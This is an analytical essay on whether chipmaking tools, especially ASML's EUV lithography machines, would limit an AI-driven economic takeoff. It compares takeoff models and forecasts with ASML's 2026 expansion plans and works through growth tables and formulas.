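| 5 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |
| Growth never speeds up | 12 months | 10 years |

If the first doubling takes three years, every figure in the table triples. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, based on how fast rats and fruit flies multiply. They imagine a final stage in which microscopic machines do the building.

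Neither method models chipmaking tools separately. The first uses an average over all American manufacturing, and the second uses the price of a robot. Davidson and Hadshar add that some other type of capital, such as factories or machines, could improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth. They also expect the first doublings to be quick, partly because existing factories could switch to making robots. A car factory might be able to do that, but it couldn't switch to making advanced chips.

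### An economy that copies itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives a more detailed version of the argument. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could operate robots as well as it could write reports, and that people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled physical work for decades. In his account, physical production has been held back because nobody can manufacture workers. Extra factories would have no staff today, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Once robots do the work, most of that output could go into building more factories.

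Binder calculates the resulting growth from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. For every type of good:

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital stock

If people consumed nothing, the economy's maximum growth rate with existing methods would be the highest rate at which every industry can satisfy this equation at once. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind Binder's article, then accounts for the costs of robots and computing, scarcer minerals and construction delays.

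| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency | 1.2 years |
| Factories run every hour of the week | 9 months |
| Emergency operation, with some output going to consumption | 2.2 years |
| Production methods redesigned for very cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

These figures describe an economy that has already reorganised itself around machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and has too few machine tools. Binder expects that, starting from the current US economy, electricity production would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

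Several of the gains would do little for chip production. Leading fabs already run day and night, so they can't gain much from longer hours. The last row relies partly on older production methods, some from as early as 1947, which used more workers and less machinery. Those methods may suit a steel mill, but nobody could make advanced chips with them, and the calculation takes its computing hardware from the 2017 economy, the only economy in the data that could build it.

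### How the tables average the toolmakers away

Chips and robots are a small part of the economy in Binder's model. He puts the cost of a server with eight H100s at $425,000, including its share of a data centre, and his central estimate is that it could replace about 130 workers. Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15 million H100s, which at that rate could do the work of about 240 million people. Plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the modelled economy still doubles in just over two years.

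This is a good reason to doubt that a shortage of chips would stop factories from multiplying. But takeoff modelers need to know whether factories can multiply the supply of chips. Binder's method can't settle that, because looking for a path on which every industry grows at the same rate assumes that chipmakers and toolmakers can keep up.

One reader of the series thought that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year might well be the main obstacle. Binder, who posts there as djbinder, answered that chips require only a small fraction of the economy's capital and that a bigger industry can make up for longer lead times. He added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. The reader replied that it depended on whether enormous spending could make up for the difficulty of expanding such a complex industry, and that chips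 might become the limit at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Someone else suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand, while production of older kinds of chips would not be.

Binder's suspicion about a larger sector seems right. The capital data cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the roughly 400 detailed industries is assigned the figure for its broad group. A fab is therefore treated as needing the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, and a maker of chipmaking tools the same as an ordinary machinery company.

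The calculation also leaves out foreign trade. No American company makes EUV machines, so this omission amounts to assuming that American machinery makers could supply them by their usual methods. Even a small industry can hold back a large one if its product has no substitute.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly corrects this. Binder allows extra time for semiconductor factories to reach full production after they are completed, and he lists the slow improvement in a new fab's yield (the share of its chips that work) among the delays that AI can't eliminate. He excludes time spent in an order queue, because it depends on how many customers are ahead and not on how long the product takes to build. This makes a large difference for ASML. Epoch AI estimates the wait for a machine at 12 to 18 months, while the Samsung engineer estimates that assembly takes four or five months,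 or seven to nine including installation in the fab. The rest of the wait could shrink if ASML and its suppliers had more capacity, but it is unclear how quickly they could add it.

Robots meant to relieve a shortage of specialised parts would also need specialised parts of their own. In Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the average doubling time for robot production is about three years, and output can't rise much above the trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearing in a robot's joints, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the current level, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit.

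### A fab engineer's estimate

An engineer at Samsung who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in fabs thinks people who study AI risk overlook manufacturing. The engineer asks how much faster chip production would grow if, starting tomorrow, AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed.

| | Growth now | Growth with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| All chip capacity | 7% a year | 8.4% to 9.1% |
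| Advanced chips (7 nm and below) | 14% a year | 16.8% to 18.2% |

The figures on the right are those on the left multiplied by 1.2 and 1.3. They apply to the next two or three years and include help from capable humanoid robots, in case AGI produces them. After three years, the world would have 8 to 11 percent more advanced capacity than it otherwise would.

In the engineer's account, AI could still find the causes of defects, plan construction, design better courses for technicians, and do engineering work hundreds of times faster than people. But the engineer argues that most of the delay comes from other things.

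**Chipmaking tools.** ASML depends on specialised suppliers, and grinding optics and testing finished machines take time however good the planning is. The engineer writes in some places that ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year, and in others that it makes that many a quarter. Only the yearly figure is close to Patel's 70. Long assembly times delay the first extra machine, but they don't limit how many machines ASML can assemble at once. The scarcity of suppliers is the stronger part of this objection.

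**Yield.** The steps in making an advanced chip affect one another in ways nobody fully understands, so a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only at full production speed, and sensors miss others. Engineers therefore have to run wafers, study the failures, adjust the process and try again. One run can take months, and getting a leading-edge process to work well has usually taken one to two years.

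AI can't shorten a trial run, but it might reduce the number a fab needs. If a fab needed six consecutive three-month runs to reach good yields, it would take 18 months. An AI that learned twice as much from each run would cut that to nine. The engineer thinks simulation would have to become almost perfect before a fab could do without trial runs. That sounds right, but halving the number of runs would be much easier.

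Some delays come from chemistry and testing. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, new equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal slow-developing faults, and particles in a cleanroom take time to settle. Together, these waits make up a modest part of a project that takes two to five years, and some can overlap with other work.

Fab builders have to put up steel and install pipes in a fixed order, and bad weather stops them. Still, VerWey found that American fabs of the 2010s took far longer to build than Japanese ones, which suggests that regulation and organisation account for much of the time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though a car factory doesn't need a cleanroom.

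The engineer also cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb for lead times, but that rule describes projects run by people, so it can't show how AI would change lead times.

The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident in the analysis of these bottlenecks and much less confident about what AGI could do. The 20 to 30 percent estimate is a guess from experience, not a calculation, and chip companies don't share most of the data that could improve it. Claude helped heavily with the research and writing and supplied some references, which the engineer checked.

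The starting growth rate matters as much as the gain from AI. The 14 percent comes from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, and describes growth under present plans. Davidson's estimate for an all-out expansion by people alone, about 25 percent a year, is higher than the engineer's estimate with AGI. Output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers also grew faster than that during 2025, by 30 percent. This figure isn't directly comparable with SEMI's, which measures capacity and includes 7 nm lines. But the comparison suggests that part of the disagreement with Davidson is about how hard the industry would try, with or without AI.

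### Robots inside a fab and robots outside it

The engineer expects humanoid robots to add very little to production, perhaps less than one percent even if they were perfectly reliable. Advanced fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair, using purpose-built machines that are more reliable than a humanoid and don't contaminate the cleanroom. A robot that confused two similar seals could ruin a tool worth $300 million, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them.

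The engineer also does not think technicians are the main shortage. Industry groups do forecast a shortage of them, and 39 percent of American technician jobs could be unfilled in 2030. But training takes 8 to 10 weeks for a beginner and two years for a full technician, and AI could improve it, which would be easier than making millions of robots.

This argument is convincing for robots that work in finished fabs, but Davidson, Hadshar and Binder mostly have in mind robots that would pour concrete for new fabs, machine parts for lithography tools and build the factories that make those parts. A fab's need for more technicians has little bearing on whether Zeiss could use 10,000 more workers for precise manual work. The engineer does address toolmaking, but assumes that ASML and its suppliers use AI for design and planning while people continue to grind the optics.

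### An industry that already feeds back into itself

A 2023 entry in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest examined takeoff models, including Davidson's, from the standpoint of the semiconductor industry. The essay accepts that broad trends are usually a better guide to the distant future than engineering details. But it argues that the models treat some of their most important numbers too hastily, and that forecasters should first find out what drives those numbers within the industry.

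For decades, engineers have used better chips to design still better ones. Chip production has grown faster than the world economy throughout that time, but its growth has never become explosive. Modelers who predict explosive growth from feedback alone have to explain why this feedback loop hasn't produced it.

An obvious explanation is that the feedback loop still needed people. Faster computers helped chip designers but didn't replace them, let alone the people who aligned the mirrors. The essay itself acknowledges that AI could differ significantly by substituting for labour much more effectively. So the history of chips is strong evidence about AI that assists engineers, but weak evidence about AI and robots that replace them.

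The essay describes two ways AI might fail to transform the world within a few decades. In one, AI companies can't earn enough from their research to pay for more of it, partly because free open-source models and public services take away their profits. That would hurt chip production early, because fabs need large investments long before they produce anything. In the other, AI improves rapidly but does little to speed up the other things AI research depends on, such as hardware.

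Two of the essay's other themes apply directly to tools. Specialised hardware is hard to repurpose, so a sudden change of technology or a shift of money from other industries helps less than a model might suggest. Large-scale industry also isn't short of ideas in the way that basic research might be, so many clever AI scientists would not relieve its main shortage. An appendix sets out problems with the nanomechanical computer in Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which Davidson and Hadshar cite in support of their final, microscopic stage. The essay gives scenarios and warning signs, not growth rates, so it can't be compared with the engineer's figure of 20 to 30 percent.

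### Thinking, waiting and building in parallel

Both sides accept that AI would speed up thinking and that some physical waiting would remain. What follows from this for growth depends, as it did with Davidson's construction times, on how much the industry can build at once. Binder gives a simple formula for an industry that has to wait for its new capacity:

growth rate = b × e^(−growth rate × delay)

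The growth rate is continuously compounded, and b is the new capacity that the industry starts building each year, as a share of the capacity already operating. If advanced chip capacity grows 14 percent a year and a fab takes two years to build, b is about 17 percent. The table varies b and the delay from these values.

| What AI changes | Growth of advanced chip capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% a year |
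| The delay falls from two years to one | 16% |
| The delay disappears | 19% |
| The industry starts 30% more capacity each year | 17% |
| The industry starts ten times as much each year | 75% |
| Ten times as much, and the delay falls to one year | 118% |

At present growth rates, construction time does little to limit growth. If AI let fabs be completed as soon as they were ordered, growth would rise only to 19 percent, slightly above the engineer's estimate. To grow much faster, the industry would have to start many more projects at once, which a two-year construction time doesn't prevent. At 75 percent growth a year, it would have about two fabs under construction for every one in operation, compared with 0.3 today.

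Delays matter much more when growth is fast. Starting ten times as much capacity would make the continuously compounded growth rate ten times as high if there were no delay, but only about four times as high with a delay of two years. Binder also concludes from the formula that further gains in productivity add little to growth when the delay is long compared with the doubling time.

The strongest points on the engineer's list are therefore about how many things people can build at once, and the weakest is about curing concrete. In lithography, ten times as much new capacity would mean about 700 EUV machines a year instead of 70. Better planning wouldn't achieve that unless Zeiss and thousands of other suppliers expanded too. Those suppliers can grow in parallel with everyone else if robots and AI-directed workers can do precision work; otherwise, the extra fabs would stand empty.

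### A gain that happens once or one that compounds

A 20 to 30 percent improvement can mean different things. Better yield gives a one-time increase in the number of good chips, because yield can't exceed 100 percent. A permanently higher growth rate adds more every year, and if each expansion makes the next one easier, the growth rate keeps rising. The table shows advanced chip capacity relative to today in each case, using the middle of the engineer's range and, for the last column, the pace at which costs have fallen across the whole economy.

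| After | 14% a year | One gain of 25%, then 14% a year | 17.5% a year | 17.5% at first, with the rate doubling every three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 15 years | 7.1 | 8.9 | 11 | 140 |

The engineer's forecast covers only two or three years, over which steady and accelerating growth are almost impossible to tell apart. Forethought's and Binder's most striking numbers are for later years. At 17 or 18 percent a year, advanced capacity would double in a little over four years, about as long as Binder expects electricity production to take. Binder expects the second doubling to take only two years, while at a steady rate it would take as long as the first. Both sides could therefore be roughly right about the first few years and still disagree by a factor of ten or more about the following decade.

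Even in Forethought's argument, AI's greater intelligence moves the process forward once, by a fixed amount, and the lasting acceleration comes from growth in production. A reader asked whether superintelligence would change the rate at which costs fall with experience, since it would need fewer experiments. The reply was that superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each unit produced, which would suddenly shorten doubling times. After that, costs would fall with each doubling of production just as before.

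That makes the experience curve for fabs and tools crucial, and neither side has measured it. For tool supply, the curve would show whether the thousandth EUV machine takes much less labour and time to build than the hundredth. Moore's law, by far the fastest case in Davidson and Hadshar's list, doesn't show this. It describes the falling cost of computing, and computing can get cheaper while the factories and machines behind it get more expensive and harder to copy.

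The engineer has named results that would settle part of the argument. One is a way of printing chips without EUV that companies could scale up quickly. Another is AI helping ASML increase its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, growth of about 75 percent a year.

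## ASML's expansion in 2026: a check on the models' growth rates

ASML plans to raise its output of EUV machines from about 65 in 2026 to about 110 in 2028, far fewer than the 200 that the Samsung engineer would take as a sign of AI speeding up toolmaking. That is still growth of 30 percent a year, or 26 percent compounded continuously, which is surprisingly close to the 22 percent that Davidson estimated for chip output without any data on tools. But ASML now expects its customers to be short of machines even with this increase, and part of the increase comes from using up spare room in its existing buildings.

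### From enough machines to too few

In October 2025, ASML (2025) told investors only that it did not expect sales to fall in 2026. A year later, it expected them to rise by 36 percent. Its plans for EUV machines changed much less. In its April 2026 results video, ASML (2026) expected to deliver at least 60 that year and, if demand held up, at least 80 in 2027. In its July results, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30 percent more for 2027, and was studying a further 30 percent increase for 2028.

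| Year of delivery | Plan in April 2026 | Plan in July 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | at least 60 | about 65 | about 65 |
| 2027 | at least 80 | about 85 | about 85 |
| 2028 | no figure | about 110 | 110, perhaps a dozen more |

These are standard, low-NA machines. ASML also makes a high-NA model, whose optics print finer patterns, but expected to ship only four or five of those in 2026. Adding them to the 65 gives Patel's figure of about 70.

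The published figures for 2025 differ. In April RTÉ described 60 machines as 25 percent more than in 2025, which implies 48. In a results interview in October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called 65 an increase of more than 50 percent (transcript in *ASML Holding NV*, 2026), which implies 43 at most. The two counts would match if the higher one included a few high-NA machines. Either way, deliveries in 2026 are growing by at least 35 percent, faster than ASML plans for either of the next two years.

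Fouquet told shareholders in April that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means", according to *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters analysis on KSL. In July an analyst asked whether 85 and then 110 machines would meet demand, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Fouquet said yes, but added that customers were still revising their forecasts. By October he expected supply to fall short in both 2027 and 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quotes him as saying that ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30 percent increase.

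Toolmakers respond to demand, but they can change the next year's output very little. In six months, demand for 2027 rose enough to create a shortage, while planned output for that year rose from 80 machines to 85, or about 6 percent. For 2028, ASML could still consider adding a dozen machines to the 110, or 11 percent.

### Spare room in existing buildings

ASML assembles its machines in enclosed bays it calls cabins. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July that ASML was moving prototypes and research machines out of some cabins so that every cabin could produce machines for customers. It was also shortening the time each machine spends in a cabin and asking its suppliers to make similar changes. ASML and its suppliers had already invested heavily in the parts that take longest to make. Fouquet said both 30 percent increases would fit into ASML's existing cleanrooms.

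ASML can expand quickly this way because it needs no new building, but it can't keep doing so. Once customers' machines fill every cabin, further growth has to come from faster assembly or new factories. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second major campus in Eindhoven on September 8, 2026. The Reuters analysis on KSL projects that the first phase will open no earlier than 2029. The growth planned for 2027 and 2028 is therefore weak evidence of how fast output could grow after that.

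Clearing out the prototypes could also mean more chips now but slower improvement later, because a cabin can either produce another of today's machines or hold a prototype of a better one. Davidson models these two effects separately. ASML says it is finding other space for the research machines and isn't sacrificing any high-NA production.

Patel expected Zeiss and other specialised suppliers to hold ASML back. In October Fouquet said they were not the limiting factor. However, *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese business site's article on the same results, reports that the supply chain does limit expansion. Fouquet knows more about ASML's suppliers than any outsider, but he has reason to reassure investors. In July Dassen described 85 machines as a balance between what customers wanted and what ASML had so far asked of itself and its supply chain, which leaves open how much more the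 suppliers could do.

Immersion machines, an older kind of lithography tool that prints through a thin layer of water, provide better evidence. In 2025 ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers ended up wanting. As a result, output was weak in early 2026, and ASML had to work with its suppliers to speed it up again. ASML now expects to ship about 130 in 2026, the same as in 2025, and plans 30 percent more for 2027. This fits Patel's claim that suppliers lag partly because they receive cautious forecasts. It also shows that suppliers can recover within a year, though returning to an earlier level of output is easier than exceeding it.

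### Faster machines, higher sales and higher prices

The number of machines understates how much lithography capacity ASML is adding, because new machines are faster. During 2026 ASML raised the speed of its main EUV model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The next model, at 260, will arrive in small numbers in 2027 and matter more in 2028, and ASML expects to reach 330 by 2031. Going from 230 to 330 in five years is growth of about 7 percent a year, compounded continuously. (These rated speeds are about three times the 75 wafers an hour that Patel used, probably because real production needs longer exposures than the ratings assume.)

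The gain is larger in 2027 because ASML will have almost stopped selling an older, slower model. Dassen said that, compared with 2026, ASML would deliver 30 percent more machines in 2027 and those machines would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from the change of models, so it won't recur every year.

ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. It told investors in January that these were the easiest and fastest way for customers to get more output. Many upgrades are mainly software, as ASML (2026) explained in its July results video, so machines lose little production time during installation. In July, ASML forecast that its sales of upgrades and servicing would grow by over 30 percent in 2026, and in October it raised that forecast to around 50 percent. It doesn't publish how much capacity the upgrades add, but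 if they made 275 installed machines 5 percent faster, that would add as much capacity as about 14 new machines, more than a fifth of a year's deliveries.

However, the newest logic and memory chips need more EUV exposures per wafer, so wafer output may grow more slowly than lithography capacity.

ASML's revenue shows much less about the growth of tool supply, because it combines all these changes with price.

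| Part of ASML's business | Expected growth in 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV machines delivered | 35% to just over 50% |
| EUV revenue | over 45% |
| Immersion machines delivered | about zero |
| All other machine revenue, including immersion | around 20% |
| Upgrades and servicing revenue | around 50% |
| Total revenue | 36% |

From 2027, price increases will make ASML's revenue a less accurate measure of equipment supply. In the past, Dassen said, customers paid for faster machines and got improvements such as sharper images for free, so prices rose roughly in line with speed, much as Patel described. But in July Dassen said the shortage gave ASML more freedom to raise prices, and by October it had finished negotiating with its main customers. The increases will take effect partly in 2027 and fully from 2028. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that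 ASML planned them despite resistance from TSMC. Using ASML's revenue to estimate chip output in those years, as Davidson once used TSMC's, would mean counting some of the price increase as extra machines.

Lithography may also be growing faster than other chipmaking tools. Chipmakers can often print a pattern with one EUV exposure that would otherwise take several rounds of older lithography, etching and deposition. Fouquet pointed out that each such switch moves spending from other tools to lithography. Companies that make etching and deposition machines could then grow more slowly than ASML without limiting chip production. But a fab needs every kind of tool, so if one of those companies fell too far behind, extra EUV machines would not help. ASML's figures therefore can't be used as a measure of total tool supply. In July its executives declined to comment on industry-wide equipment spending.

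### How the growth compares with the models

Davidson's 22 percent is for chip output, so it is fairly compared with growth in the number of installed machines rather than growth in deliveries. The table starts from 275 installed EUV machines, the middle of Patel's range, and adds ASML's planned deliveries without the extra dozen.

| Year | Machines delivered | Installed at year's end | Growth in installed machines, compounded continuously |
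|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 21% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 22% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 23% |

The average is 22 percent, the same as Davidson's figure. It would be 24 percent if the industry started with 250 machines, or 21 percent if it started with 300. Faster machines and upgrades would make lithography capacity grow faster than this, but extra exposures per wafer would bring the growth of wafer output back down. The net growth rate is probably still well within Davidson's plausible range of 10 to 40 percent.

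Dean's forecast also holds up well. In it, wafer production grows 1.25-fold a year once AI can no longer take wafers from other products, and the number of installed EUV machines will grow by about 25 percent a year in ordinary terms. Epoch AI's 2024 range of 5 to 20 percent a year for leading-edge wafers looks low by comparison. So does the Samsung engineer's estimate that advanced chip capacity would grow at most 18 percent a year with AGI, since ASML plans faster growth in installed machines without AGI. However, those forecasts are for wafers or fab capacity, and some of the capacity in the engineer's estimate doesn't use EUV machines.

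ASML's plan is well ahead of Patel's March forecast of about 100 machines in 2030, but it raises the installed total in 2028 by only 4 percent. The plan gives 535 installed machines that year, compared with 515 under the forecast if we assume 90 deliveries in 2028. The gap would widen after 2028 if deliveries kept growing. If they stayed at 110 a year, growth in the installed total would fall to about 16 percent by 2030.

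Davidson's 22 percent rate assumes an all-out effort. ASML's effort falls short of that, which suggests that the industry could grow faster, so the match with ASML's expansion doesn't confirm the rate. For example, ASML hasn't trained thousands of optics workers ahead of orders, and its customers and their investors still worry about overbuilding. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, attributed the fall in ASML's valuation mainly to doubts about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, according to KSL.

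The expansion also had advantages that would not last through a long takeoff. ASML could clear cabins and use long-lead parts capacity that it and its suppliers had already paid for. An all-out effort might therefore exceed 26 percent annual growth for a few years but fail to sustain 22 percent for ten. Two years of plans are too little evidence to tell, and most of the machines in those plans have not been built yet.

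### What extra money can buy

By July, customers had ordered nearly all the EUV machines that ASML planned to make in 2027, and a large number for 2028. By October, some wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030, but ASML has not accepted those orders yet. Dassen said the company didn't want to promise all its machines to the first few customers and then have to turn away another. One possible new customer is Elon Musk's proposed TeraFab, which has not made a chip yet.

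ASML now asks customers for down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if they cancel. 虎嗅网 reports that ASML's contract liabilities, which include payments for machines it hasn't delivered, rose from €3.37 billion at the start of 2026 to €9.3 billion. Larger deposits make expansion less risky for ASML and its suppliers.

This is hard to reconcile with GATE, in which more money always buys more computing power within the year. Upgrades do add lithography capacity quickly, but only to the extent that existing machines can be made faster. More money has a larger effect on output in 2028, and probably a larger one still once the new campus opens. GATE's adjustment cost is the same however far ahead the planner orders. A more realistic version would make expansion very expensive within a year and much cheaper with three or four years' notice.

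The order books don't show whether GATE's costs are too high or too low, though. In GATE, a shortage drives up the price until buyers want no more than the industry can supply. In 2026, ASML's customers mostly waited for machines at close to the old prices. They could probably have paid much more. At $300 million each, RTÉ's upper figure for an EUV machine, all 85 planned for 2027 would cost about $26 billion. TSMC alone expected to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on fabs and equipment in 2026. There is no public sign that anyone offered ASML ten times the normal price, the average in GATE when the compute stock doubles in a year, and it is unknown how many extra machines such an offer would produce.

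TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to limit its expansion. This is consistent with ASML's warning, since a chipmaker that orders early enough can get the machines it needs while others go without. The memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also reserving EUV machines, and if they received too few, a memory shortage could limit the world's supply of AI chips even if TSMC could make more processors.

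## What changes when tool supply grows slowly, quickly or with AI's help

ASML expects demand for EUV machines to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. Such a shortage would slow a takeoff less if money and AI can speed up chip production, and the models and forecasts make very different assumptions about how much each can.

| Model or forecast | How it limits chip supply | Central number | Evidence behind it | Can AI relax the limit? | Is toolmaking capacity a stock of its own? |
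|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Fixed growth rate for chip output | 22% a year, plausibly 10–40% | TSMC's revenue, wartime munitions, fab construction times | Only by speeding up the whole economy | No |
| GATE | Price that rises with the speed of expansion | 10 times the normal price to double the compute stock in a year | Fab construction times and the modellers' judgement | Only by making the planner richer | No |
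| Dean | Path fixed in advance | Chip area grows 1.65-fold a year, later 1.25-fold | Expansion plans for packaging and memory | No | No |
| Patel | Count of EUV machines | About 100 deliveries in 2030 | Chip designs and suppliers' plans | No | No, though installed machines are |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Doubling time for robots and factories | About a year at first | Factory output, capital and robot costs | Yes, AI and robots do the work | No |
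| Binder | Fastest rate at which every industry can supply the others | Doubling in 1.2 years in an emergency | US input-output tables | Yes, AI and robots do the work | Only inside broad industry groups |
| The Samsung engineer | Physical steps that AI can't skip | 14% a year, or 17–18% with AGI | Industry forecasts and experience in a fab | Slightly | No |

The forecasters who go into the most detail about chipmaking (Patel, Dean and the Samsung engineer) leave out AI's help or expect little of it. Davidson, Hadshar and Binder expect AI to help much more, but their figures average chipmakers together with the rest of industry. So the two groups disagree about AI partly because they differ on whether chipmaking resembles other manufacturing.

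None of the models treats toolmaking capacity, such as ASML's assembly halls and Zeiss's trained optics workers, as a separate stock that takes time to build up. Davidson's model and GATE track the stock of compute, and Patel tracks the machines in fabs. Toolmaking capacity, fab machines and compute all take time to build up, so computing power probably responds more slowly to a decision to expand than most of these models imply.

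### What faster deliveries do to the number of installed machines

A simple illustrative model shows how long faster deliveries take to matter. The industry starts with 100 machines in use, 20 of them delivered in the past year, and no machine ever retires. In three cases, deliveries then grow by 10, 30 or 60 percent a year. In a fourth, they grow by 30 percent a year for two years, then by 60, 120 and 240 percent in the next three years as AI and robots begin to help.

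The real starting ratio for EUV machines is close to this one. Live in the Future estimates that fabs use 280 of them, near the middle of Patel's range of 250 to 300. ASML planned to deliver about 65 more in 2026, which would bring the total to about 340 at the end of that year. Those deliveries would be 19 percent of the total. The ratio was similar a year earlier, as ASML delivered 48 machines in 2025 according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand* (2026). The EUV columns below start from 340 machines and 65 deliveries.

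| Yearly growth in deliveries | Invented industry, after 3 years | Invented industry, after 5 years | EUV machines, end of 2029 | EUV machines, end of 2031 | EUV deliveries in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 times the start | 2.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 105 |
| 30% | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.2 times | 241 |
| 60% | 2.7 times | 6.1 times | 2.6 times | 5.8 times | 682 |
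| 30%, 30%, 60%, 120%, 240% | 2.1 times | 7.4 times | 2.1 times | 7.1 times | 1,315 |

After three years, the invented industry has only about 1.5 times as many machines if the yearly supply of tools grows 60 percent a year instead of 10 percent. The difference in chips is smaller because the extra machines have had little time to work. If every machine makes the same number of chips a year, starting the year after it arrives, the faster growth yields 13 percent more chips over three years and 45 percent more over five.

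AI's help comes too late to matter much in a short takeoff. In the last row, the industry has 5 percent more machines after three years than it would with steady growth of 30 percent, and more than twice as many after five years. Even then, it has made 13 percent fewer chips in total than it would have with steady growth of 60 percent, because more than half of its machines arrived in the final year.

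The last row would also require ASML to deliver about 1,300 EUV machines in 2031, twenty times as many as in 2026. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025, and those that make parts for EUV machines would have to expand about as much. Epoch AI thinks that robots and AI-optimised designs could shorten construction and delivery times, but calls such effects very speculative.

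ASML's plan to deliver 30 percent more machines in 2027, and perhaps another 30 percent in 2028, fits both the second row and the last, so we can't tell from deliveries until 2029 whether growth is steady or the start of an AI-driven acceleration. Earlier signs would have to come from inside the industry, such as Zeiss training optics workers much faster or making mirrors with far fewer of them.

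Newer machines are also faster. ASML rates its current main model at 230 wafers an hour and the previous one at 160. If all 340 machines at the start were the older model and every later delivery was the newer one, 30 percent growth in deliveries would multiply capacity by 2.4 in three years instead of 2.0. The true figure lies between the two, since many installed machines are already the newer model.

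### How much of the gap more chips can cross

Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude, and his median takeoff lasts about three years. The contribution of more chips is easy to calculate:

orders of magnitude = instantaneous growth rate × years ÷ 2.303

The table applies this to the low, middle and high values of Davidson's range for chip output. In the last column, growth from all other sources stays at the level that would cross the gap in exactly three years if chip output grew 22 percent.

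| Growth in chip output | Multiple after three years | Orders of magnitude | Share of the gap | Effect on a three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.13 | 3% | About six weeks longer |
| 22% | 1.9 | 0.29 | 7% | None |
| 40% | 3.3 | 0.52 | 13% | About two months shorter |

Even the lowest and highest values in the range barely change the length of a three-year takeoff. Crossing four orders of magnitude in that time requires effective compute to grow at a continuously compounded rate of 307 percent a year, and growth in the number of chips contributes only 22 of those percentage points. A sudden change in tool deliveries would have an even smaller effect.

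Davidson's estimates of what human investment alone would achieve after wake-up show roughly where the rest could come from.

| Source of growth | Yearly rate | Orders of magnitude in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of the world's chips for one training run | 75% | 0.98 |
| Better software | 31% | 0.40 |
| Better chips | about 30% | 0.39 |
| More chips | 22% | 0.29 |
| Total | 158% | 2.06 |

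Human investment therefore covers only about half of the gap in three years. In Davidson's model, AI has to cover most of the rest by speeding up research, mainly in software and chip design rather than chip manufacturing. This focus is the main reason the length of takeoff depends so little on tool supply. If AI instead worked mainly on building fabs and lithography machines, its contribution would arrive much later.

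The share of chips used in one training run can also rise suddenly. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a company that buys most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia and makes the largest training run 100 times bigger, which would require no extra chipmaking machines. If the whole gap were only two orders of magnitude, takeoff could be extremely fast.

Davidson points out that takeoff will probably be slower if developers make their training runs as large as possible before it begins, because less room remains for a sudden jump. He doesn't recommend this, partly because bigger training runs might bring wake-up forward by years. But scaling up training runs early would make chip supply more important. Without the first row of the table, human investment contributes only 1.08 orders of magnitude in three years, and additional chips account for over a quarter of that.

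Davidson acknowledges as a weakness that his model doesn't separate AI chips from other chips. It therefore misses the faster growth that AI chips can have while wafers can still be shifted to them from phones and PCs.

### The number of AIs and the growth that follows

A chip shortage limits how many AIs can run more than it limits training. Halving the world's chips halves the number of AIs at work, while halving the chips for the largest training run reduces its compute by 0.3 orders of magnitude, less than a tenth of a gap of four orders of magnitude.

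The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates how many AIs could run at once by dividing the world's total computing power by the amount needed for the most demanding task. In one example, a developer uses 10³² effective operations over four months to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. The developer then uses a tenth of that computing power to run about 100 million copies, each needing 10¹⁶ operations a second.

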